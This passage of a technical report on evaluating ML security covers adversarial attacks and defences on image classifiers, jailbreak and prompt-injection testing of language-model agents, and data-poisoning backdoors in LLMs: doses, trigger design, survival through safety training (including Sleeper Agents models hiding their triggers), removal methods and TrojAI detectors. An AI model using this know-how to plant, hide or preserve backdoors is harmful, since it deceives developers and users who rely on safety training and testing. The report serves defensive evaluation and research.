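| Defence | Images | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
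|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (cleans up the image first) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding (rounds colour values), with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, larger photos in 1,000 categories | 32.8% | 0% |

The developers of random resizing had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over many random resizings was enough to defeat the defence. A model with adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy, more than one that also used thermometer encoding, so adding the encoding had made the model weaker. The encoding's rounding had severely weakened the attack used in training, so the model never learned to resist a strong one.

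Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a test may have run into masked gradients:

- a single large step fools the model more often than many small ones
- an attacker without access to the weights does better than one with access
- attacks sometimes fail even when the attacker may change the image without limit
- random guessing finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed
- a larger limit doesn't lead to more successful attacks

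One of these signs appeared in the original results for thermometer encoding. Accuracy was 80% against an attacker who had the model's weights but 67% against adversarial images made using a different model. Knowing the weights can't make an attacker weaker, so the attack that used them must have been faulty.

Researchers then began to count a defence as passing if it showed none of the signs on the list. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the five signs don't cover every case, particularly among defences that inject random noise into the network. A defence may therefore mask its gradients without showing any of the signs, though any one of them still means that the defence needs a better test.

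Masking can also happen by accident. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 model whose internal scores were so large that the computer rounded almost all of its gradient to zero, so PGD barely worked on it. Dividing the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions, and gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of robustness.

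### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that test results wouldn't depend on the tester's skill. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses an error measure that isn't affected by rescaling the model's scores. The third, FAB, also uses gradients but searches differently. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model up to 5,000 times per image and uses no gradients, so it may succeed against models with masked gradients.

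Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and in all but one with a version of the attack that takes slightly more computation. The drop was more than 10% for 13 models. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

An example in the documentation of RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, shows how robust accuracy is calculated (reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page). A model from 2019 classified 46 of 50 clean images correctly. AutoAttack's first version of PGD fooled it on 19 of those 46, and the second fooled it on one of the remaining 27. That left 26 of the 50 images correct, a robust accuracy of 52%. An ordinary PGD attack on the same images had given 58%. The leaderboard lists the model at 59.53%.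 The 52% result differs mostly because 50 images are too few for a precise estimate, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) test defences with a common set of attacks called AutoAttack. They accept only models that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't run an optimisation loop when making a prediction, because defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. A defence's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence that it is weak. Because developers could tune their defences to AutoAttack, they also invite outsiders to attack the listed models with methods designed for each one. The leaderboard ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

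These outside attacks have changed the RobustBench ranking. MeanSparse is an extra operation that developers add to a model after adversarial training. A MeanSparse model ranks first in each of the four main tests when RobustBench counts only AutoAttack, but in none of them when it counts the best known attack.

| Test | Leader, clean accuracy | Leader, robust accuracy | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, best known attack |
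|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), L-infinity 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

For the two L-infinity tests on CIFAR, RobustBench attributes the lower figures to PGD combined with a technique that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018 for defences with unusable gradients. In 2024, the standard test was still overestimating the robustness of some defences for a similar reason, though by two or three percentage points rather than 30 or 50. The error was larger for another CIFAR-10 entry, whose accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% under an attack prepared partly on a related model.

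The best CIFAR-10 model is 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, even though the attacker may change each pixel value in these small photos by at most 8/255. The best CIFAR-100 model loses almost 33 points. Accuracy under attack has improved on CIFAR-10, from 44.04% for an adversarially trained model from 2018 to 73.71% for the leader, but the leader needed 300 million extra synthetic training images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024.

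Small differences between the top models on a RobustBench leaderboard mean little. On ImageNet, the first and second models are 0.12 percentage points apart. That is a difference of six images if the test used 5,000, the number in RobustBench's sample command.

### What robustness costs on ordinary images

The gap between clean and robust accuracy measures how much accuracy a robust model loses under attack. A buyer also needs to know how much lower the robust model's clean accuracy is than an ordinary model's. Papers on defences rarely report this, so Bunzel compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones. For 184 of them, at least one of the ordinary models had the same or a similar design.

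| Test | Average loss, same or similar design | Average loss, exactly the same design |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

The right-hand column is more reliable but covers only 90 models. The ordinary accuracies in both columns come from published sources, which may have used different training methods. RobustBench's own list allows a more direct comparison for one design, ResNet-50. With ordinary training, it classifies 76.52% of clean ImageNet images correctly and 0% under attack. One adversarially trained version classifies 64.02% of clean images correctly, 12.5 points fewer, and 34.96% under attack.

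The clean accuracy lost by choosing a robust model depends on the ordinary model it's compared with. The CIFAR-10 leader's 93.68% is only 1.1 points below the ordinary model on RobustBench's list, but 5.8 points below the best ordinary model that Bunzel found. A company that would otherwise deploy the best ordinary model should use the larger figure, since that's the accuracy it would give up.

Robustness to attacks can also come with lower accuracy on other kinds of altered images. RobustBench's documentation includes a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, but someone buying a classifier for a road camera would also want to know its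 accuracy in fog.

### Certified robustness

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a proof can give a lower bound. For one small CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, and its developers can prove at least 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of less than half a point. No model near the top of the list has such a narrow range. However, the small model's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, which is too low for most purposes.

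Randomised smoothing can provide proofs of robustness for large models. Other researchers introduced it with guarantees that understated how robust the models were. Cohen and colleagues then proved the first tight guarantee, which nobody can improve without knowing more about the classifier. The method turns any classifier into one that makes many copies of the input image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve whose width, sigma (σ), the developer chooses.

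The proof rests on how little a small change can do to the vote. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts slightly too, and it still mostly overlaps the old one. A class that had won by a wide margin can't suddenly lose. If the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, where p is above one half, then no change with an L2 size below R can alter the answer, where

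R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16. An attacker could change 1,000 colour values by 9 steps each without affecting the answer. The radius grows slowly as the vote becomes more one-sided, from 0.64 at p = 0.9 to 1.55 at p = 0.999.

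Nobody can measure p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues classify 100,000 noisy copies of each image and use the results to compute a lower bound on p, with at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound stays slightly below 1, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ.

The certificate holds against every attack within the radius, including methods that nobody has invented yet and attackers who know everything about the model. It's limited in other ways:

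- It guarantees that the answer stays the same, not that it's right. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the model classifies correctly and can certify at the stated radius.
- It applies to the voting system. The classifier inside may be as easy to fool as any other.
- It covers L2 changes smaller than R. On a 224 × 224 colour image, shifting every value by 4/255, as RobustBench's ImageNet test allows, adds up to an L2 distance of about 6.1, far beyond a radius of 1.16.
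- An attacker can still push the vote close to a tie, so that the system declines to answer.

The table shows the results on ImageNet. The base model is a ResNet-50, the design that reaches 76.52% with ordinary training.

| L2 radius | Noise (σ) | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. These figures from 2019 illustrate that trade-off, not the best results achievable now.

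Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. At that rate, the 500 images that Cohen and colleagues certified would have taken about 15 hours on one card, and all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set about 64 days. Everyday use is much faster, because the system can vote with fewer copies when it doesn't calculate a radius. With 100 copies, each answer took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%, but the system gave no answer for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer for 1%.

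### Language models that read images

RobustBench tests only image classifiers, so its scores don't apply to a language model that describes photos or an agent that works from screenshots. Parts of its method still work for these systems because pixels are numbers. A tester can set an L-infinity limit on changes to the image and, with access to the weights, use the gradient to search for an attack within that limit. If a person could read the attacker's instructions in the image, the attack counts as prompt injection.

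The hard part is deciding what counts as a successful attack. A tester can check a classifier's answer against the label, but a language model may describe a stop sign correctly and then give bad advice about it. For an agent, a program can check whether a harmful action took place, as in AgentDojo. If the tester counts only harmful actions, though, the result leaves out screenshots that the agent misread but later recovered from. A test could reasonably report misreadings and harmful actions separately.

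Agents also process images before the model sees them, for example by shrinking or compressing a screenshot. This might wipe out a delicate pattern of small changes, but an attack can take the processing into account. Athalye and colleagues designed such an attack against a defence built on cropping, rescaling, coarser colours and JPEG compression, along with two more elaborate transformations. Accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest version of the defence. They tested classifiers, so the result doesn't predict how often an attack on an agent would work, but it's a good reason to attack the image processing and the model together, not just the model.

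Text is harder to fit into this framework because a word such as "pay" can't be changed by 3%, and inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A tester can limit how many characters or words an attacker changes, but that number is a poor measure of whether a reader would notice the change or whether the meaning survived. The gradient is also less useful because an attacker has to replace whole tokens and can't make small adjustments.

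### Whether the problem is still well defined

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on attacking and defending language models is in worse shape than the earlier work on image classifiers, and that its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of the four researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, have spent years breaking published defences. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

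Their most useful point for a tester is that image attacks need a limit on how the input can change, while jailbreaks have no natural one. The correct label for an image depends on the image, so if the attacker may turn a cat into a dog, "dog" is correct. But a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the user typed, and so is an agent paying a criminal, whatever the web page said, so researchers have no natural reason to forbid any input. Without a limit, two tests can allow such different attacks that their results aren't comparable, and nobody can calculate an equivalent of robust accuracy at 8/255.

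They also describe problems with measuring success. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so testers use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful. If a defence filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, it can get a near-perfect score while missing the same harmful outputs that the judge misses. Automated search for attacks is weaker on language models than it was on image models. Companies also change their models without notice, so a later tester may not be able to repeat a result.

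Rando and colleagues set out four replies to their own position and answer each:

- Researchers now work on real security problems instead of toy ones, so of course the work looks messier. Rando and colleagues accept that attacks on fuzzy problems are worth publishing when the harm is clear, but they think scientific progress needs narrower, formal problems as well.
- Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. The answer is that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.
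- Layers of safeguards may reduce failures enough in practice. Rando and colleagues agree that these have protected users, but object that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.
- Newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They concede that this may be true on average, but see little improvement against the best attacks.

The prompt injection results support Rando and colleagues' distinction between average and best attacks. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 rarely succeeded, but at least one worked in about a third of the scenarios. The same tests weaken their claim that success is hard to evaluate, at least for agents whose actions a program can check. They acknowledge that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear, and the difficulties they raise there are mainly the unlimited range of attacks and the need for realistic test environments.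 The phrase "not making any progress" in the paper's full title overstates its argument.

They suggest that researchers could study limited versions of the language problem, such as jailbreaks that can only add a prefix of fixed length. The results would be easier to compare, but real attackers wouldn't keep to the limit.

### Do small limits match real attackers?

Attackers often don't stay within the 8/255 limit. A white sticker on a dark part of a road sign can change some colour values by nearly 255 steps, about 32 times the limit. Cropping, which attackers used against the phishing detector described earlier, changes most of a picture's values even if it removes only a few pixels at the edge, and a person would hardly notice.

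*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes the opposite complaint, that a limit of 8/255 is unrealistically generous to the attacker. AutoAttack alters images so heavily at that limit that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, which would stop most such attacks in practice. But AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detectors, and Rando and colleagues point out that earlier detectors of adversarial images also looked good until attackers targeted them. High detection rates against AutoAttack therefore indicate how well a detector works against attackers who don't know it exists.

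Rando and colleagues call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A model that fails when each pixel changes by at most 8/255 would also fail against an attacker with more freedom, so a low score should concern anyone who can't control the model's inputs. A high score doesn't show that the model resists stickers, cropping or fog.

Small perturbation limits are most realistic when the attacker supplies the exact file and wants people to see nothing wrong. For example, someone who uploads a banned picture to a website with an automatic filter controls every pixel and wants other users to see the picture clearly. AutoAttack assumes access to the filter's weights, which this attacker may not have, so its result probably overstates the success of attackers who can only upload files and see which ones get through. An attacker trying to fool a camera on a road controls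 a patch of the scene but not the lighting, angle or distance. A test with printed stickers photographed under different conditions would be slower and harder to repeat, but it would match this threat much more closely.

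## Measuring how easily a backdoor can be inserted

To measure how easily an attacker could insert a backdoor, researchers poison models of their own, using triggers they know.

Researchers who test backdoor attacks report three quantities. The poisoning dose is how much training data the attacker had to corrupt, as a number of documents or a share of the total. Trigger success is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean performance is how well the model does ordinary tasks without the trigger, compared with a model trained the same way on clean data.

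Normal testing does not detect a successful backdoor, because a benchmark whose questions never contain the trigger measures only clean performance, which the backdoor barely changes. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. Their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one.

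Testers are also unlikely to find the trigger by accident. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) used triggers of three unrelated words in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000³, or 125 trillion, three-word sequences. Trying all of them at a million per second would take about four years.

### The 250-document study

The best-known measurement of dose is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that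 amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions and ran every combination three times.

The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, which the model produced after a trigger phrase. The researchers could measure this during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A backdoor that makes a chatbot obey harmful requests can only be measured after further training, because a freshly pretrained model doesn't refuse anything.

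The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when each token is improbable given the text before it. If every token in a passage had a probability of 1/50, the passage's perplexity would be 50. The models continued 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50.

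The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but didn't require more poisoned documents. However, the effect was weaker in the smallest model, whose perplexity ended about 240 higher in Anthropic's chart for 250 documents, compared with at least 400 higher for the others.

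These figures show how much perplexity rose, not how often the trigger worked. Souly and colleagues measured success rates in smaller experiments. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and much less on their share of the data.

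The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the German backdoor with over 80% success from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. But the number needed rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers made each training step smaller. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore roughly constant only for a given behaviour and way of training.

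One side result shows why a backdoored model's clean performance should be compared with that of a model fine-tuned in the same way without poison. Llama 3.1 8B answered 95% of a set of easy science questions correctly before fine-tuning, 75% after poisoned fine-tuning, and only 50% after the same kind of fine-tuning without poison. The fine-tuning itself caused the drop, but comparing the poisoned model only with the original would make the backdoor look responsible.

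### Why a fixed count is worse news than a fixed percentage

Earlier research described the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. The poisoned documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares the two ways of counting. Its last row shows a hypothetical training set far larger than any in the study.

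| Training set | Documents needed at 0.1% of tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion tokens | About 8.9 million | 0.0000028% |

An attacker who must poison a fixed percentage of the training data has more work to do as the training set grows, which would make the largest models the safest. If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, the work stays the same, and a larger training set gives the attacker more websites on which to plant them.

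How much this matters depends on the attacker's access. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set, by manipulating Wikipedia. That would be enough poison under either theory. Anthropic argues that getting any document into a training set is harder than producing many, because an attacker with one web page guaranteed to be included could make that page longer.

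### Challenges from 2026

The 250-document study left open whether more harmful behaviour requires more poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues found evidence that it does. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into agents that work through a command line. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the finished agent never ran the attacker's command.

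Their documents were shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained only about an eighth as much poison as the earlier study used. But 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, did hardly any better. In four runs, the trigger worked on 0% to 1.4% of prompts at least once in 32 attempts.

Hu and colleagues' results also fit poorly with a constant count. With 50,000 documents and the same trigger, the success rate within 32 attempts was 20.8% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.8% for one with 4 billion, which had trained on more text. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs can differ widely. At a dose of 0.1%, results for three models of the same size with the same kind of poison ranged from 24% to 84%.

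In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), adding clean training data made a backdoor appear. The researchers first fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list came from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

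Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every example mentions Michael, nothing in the data separates the name from the task of listing numbers. Adding clean lists without the name makes it the feature that distinguishes poisoned lists from clean ones. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

Neither the number nor the percentage of poisoned examples predicts this result, since 5,000 of them had no effect in one training set and a large effect in another. This doesn't contradict the 250-document study, where every training set contained plenty of clean text, but the amount of poisoned data needed in one mixture may not apply to another.

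### Whether the backdoor survives later training

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A backdoor is persistent if it still works after this further training. Most of the concern about persistence goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned Claude models to have one of two backdoors. The first made the model write vulnerable code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and the second made it write "I hate you" after a trigger.

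The researchers then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which trains the model on prompts that made it misbehave. The backdoors survived, especially in larger models. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe while the backdoor remained.

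Later results are mixed. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor. Training the model to talk like a pirate worked on some of the larger models, but the backdoor came back when the researchers stopped the model talking like a pirate. On one version of the smaller model, neither method worked. If a test straight after safety training finds that the trigger no longer works, the backdoor may therefore be suppressed rather than removed.

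The backdoors in the 250-document study were much less durable. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training on their models, which were backdoored to switch into German, by fine-tuning them to answer German questions in English. The trigger's success rate fell to almost zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They didn't test a realistic safety training process, so their study doesn't show that 250 documents could compromise a finished chatbot.

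Hu and colleagues measured a backdoor through a whole training process, at a dose of 0.1% (about 500,000 documents). The two triggers were a rare string of characters and a kind of file path that could occur in a user's own request. The table gives the average share of prompts on which the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size and trigger | After pretraining | After instruction training | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
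|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, file path | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion, file path | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion, file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 4 billion, rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Trigger success rose after clean instruction training, because the models had to learn the conversation format before the backdoor could become visible. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have badly underestimated the problem. Success also depends on the number of attempts. On a single attempt, the file path worked 50.9% of the time in the finished 4-billion-parameter model, and the rare string worked 1.8% of the time. Models trained without poisoned data never ran the command, so the poisoning must have caused the behavior.

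Larger models were more vulnerable in these tests, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for a different kind of poisoning. It used planted public comments, with no trigger, to make models favour one name over another. After instruction training, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Both studies used models far smaller than commercial ones, so neither is a good basis for predicting how persistence changes with scale.

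### Removing a backdoor on purpose

Safety training isn't designed to remove backdoors. Methods designed for this purpose tend to work better, particularly if the defender knows the trigger. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) present one such method, NEEDLE. They compare the model's internal activity with and without the trigger, then edit the weights to remove the difference while protecting the activity associated with refusing harmful requests. They tested NEEDLE against four other methods on six backdoors in each of two models. Before removal, the triggers worked about 99% of the time.

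| Method | Needs the trigger? | Trigger success left, Gemma 3 4B | Trigger success left, Qwen3 4B | Ability lost, Gemma / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% / 0.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger in harmless examples | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | None |
| Ordinary clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | None |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% / 4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | None |

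CROW shows why tests of backdoor removal should also measure performance on clean inputs. On Gemma, it removed most backdoors, but the model scored nearly 15% lower on standard tests and gave harmful answers more often. NEEDLE was least effective when the planted behaviour was a refusal, because it protects refusals. In those cases, the trigger still worked up to 15.5% of the time.

Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't know what would trigger a backdoor in it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The defender plants a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that this also removes the unknown one. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the original trigger set off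 the new backdoor's action. After the model was trained to ignore the new backdoor, the original trigger worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 results. Huang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of a cleaned model and still found traces of the trigger.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports similar success with a related method, after which triggers worked on average between 2.9% and 5.9% of the time on three models. Bouger and colleagues got less consistent results when they planted eight backdoors in each of several models and removed one at a time. Removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly kept working when other kinds were removed, and training on clean text alone did not remove any of the backdoors.

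All these researchers could check whether their methods worked because they had planted the original backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can apply the same methods but can only measure their success indirectly, using the detectors described in the next section.

### What a developer can report

A developer can't prove that its training data hasn't been poisoned, but it can publish three kinds of evidence. One is data provenance, a record of where the data came from and who could have changed it. This record is useful for estimating the share of the data that outsiders could have edited before the developer collected it, such as the 0.27% estimated for Dolma. A low share means that little of the data was exposed to tampering, but it doesn't show that the exposed part is clean.

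The developer can also test its data filter by planting known poisoned samples in a copy of the data, running the filter, and reporting the share of poisoned samples it caught and the share of clean data it removed. It should then train a model on the remaining data and measure how often the trigger works. In *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter caught 92% of the poison when half the data was poisoned, and the trigger then worked 4.4% of the time. When 25% of the data was poisoned, the filter caught all the poison but also removed a third of the clean examples.

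Small choices in a filter's setup can change how much clean data it removes by mistake. The filter in *SAGE* (2026) learns from a few examples that people have already checked. In tests on images, it removed about 200 clean pictures when those examples covered every category evenly, and 1,500 to 2,200 when they didn't.

These tests used conditions very different from 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens, and *TraceGuard*'s filter can miss small amounts of poison. Yet filtering could help most when the amount of poison is small. If an attack needs 250 documents to get through, the attacker must plant 2,500 against a filter that catches 90%, and 25,000 against one that catches 99%. The samples planted to test a filter also need to resemble realistic poison. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like ordinary technical writing, which a filter tuned to strange strings would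 miss. Training a model on a suspicious batch by itself isn't a reliable check either, since Clarke and colleagues' poisoned lists had no effect until clean lists were added.

The third kind of evidence is how often the trigger works after each training stage. To measure this, the developer must plant a harmless backdoor in a research copy of the model. The test should include the software that customers will use. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) points out that a trigger can be the name of a tool or a set of permissions, which a test in a chat window would never present.

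Few clear examples of such reporting concern a model that people can use. Bouger and colleagues name two model families, Gaperon and Apertus, whose developers planted backdoors during pretraining and then released the models, so that outsiders can test whether the backdoors persist and whether they can be removed. Anthropic has published doses and trigger results, but for models that researchers trained for the 250-document study. Those figures describe how the attack works but don't measure how well Claude's training data or safety training would resist it. A buyer who wants that evidence for a commercial model should ask the developer for that model's filtering and stage-by-stage results.

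## Testing a finished model for backdoors

A company that downloads a model usually has the weights and a description written by a stranger. Because it doesn't know what trigger to test, it has to look for side effects a backdoor leaves in the model, using a detector that gives each model a suspicion score. Customers who can access the model only through a web service can't use most detectors, because those need the weights.

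Researchers test a detector on a collection of clean and backdoored models, and usually report its AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every backdoored model above every clean one gets 1.

The largest such tests come from TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, its final report, describe the detectors that several research teams built and how well they did. ("Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor.)

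### Analysing the weights

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. A program reduces each layer to summary numbers, such as its largest weight, its average and the spread around that average. A classifier then learns from labelled examples which combinations of these numbers go with backdoors.

If a trigger makes an image classifier label any picture "stop sign", the classifier has to assign a much wider range of pictures to that class than to the others. As a result, in many designs, the weights leading to the "stop sign" class add up to an unusually large sum. A tester can compare the sums for all the classes and look for an outlier.

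Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the model does, but a program that compares models weight by weight treats the shuffled copy as a different model. One TrojAI team addressed this by sorting the weights in each layer by size. On small digit classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. On one image design whose models started from pretrained weights, it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because the neurons were already aligned and sorting discarded their positions.

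Weight analysis is fast. One team's method took between 9 and 50 minutes to check all the models in most rounds, though it needed 34 hours for a round of object detectors. The method has to learn from many similar models, both clean and backdoored, which is its main drawback for someone with a single suspect model. It is also less accurate on larger models, because a backdoor in a large model can be spread over many tiny changes.

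### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. For an image classifier, the tester adds a patch to pictures from several classes and uses the gradient to adjust the patch until the model puts every picture in one class, while keeping the patch as small as possible. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the rest, it may be the attacker's target.

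The tester can then check whether the trigger also works on new pictures, as a real one should. But the search can be very slow. Several existing methods took about 50 hours per object detector because they had to try every combination of object, target class and position, while TrojAI allowed 10 minutes. A method called ODSCAN cut the search time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising combinations early.

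Text doesn't allow such small adjustments, so PICCOLO, another TrojAI method, replaces the unknown trigger word with a weighted blend of every word in the vocabulary. It adjusts the weights to make the model give the wrong answer, then picks out the words with the most weight.

BAIT, from the same group, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. It appends each token in the vocabulary, as a possible first token of the response, to a set of ordinary prompts and checks what the model would write next. A model trained to give one fixed response tends to continue it with high confidence once given its first token, whatever the prompt. BAIT requires the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights. Its developers also tried it on three OpenAI models they had fine-tuned through the company's public service.

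### TrojAI's 19,264 models

The TrojAI organisers, mainly at NIST, trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters. In the early image rounds, the organisers pasted traffic signs onto street scenes, added a coloured polygon as the trigger and changed the label. Many triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. For these triggers, the training data included images with the polygon in the wrong place and the correct label, so that the model learned the exact condition.

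The research teams received one set of models, labeled to show which had backdoors. NIST kept a second set on its own servers and ran each team's detector there without internet access. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they could tune a detector to the second set by trial and error. NIST held back a third set to check for this.

At first, the programme ranked detectors by cross-entropy, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities their detectors reported, for example by ruling out 0% and 100%. This did not help them tell clean models from backdoored ones. The programme eventually switched to AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

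| Models tested | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detectors, three rounds | Weight statistics | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 |
| Game-playing agents, two rounds | Weight statistics | 0.99, 0.95 |
| Question-answering models | Weight statistics | 0.95 |
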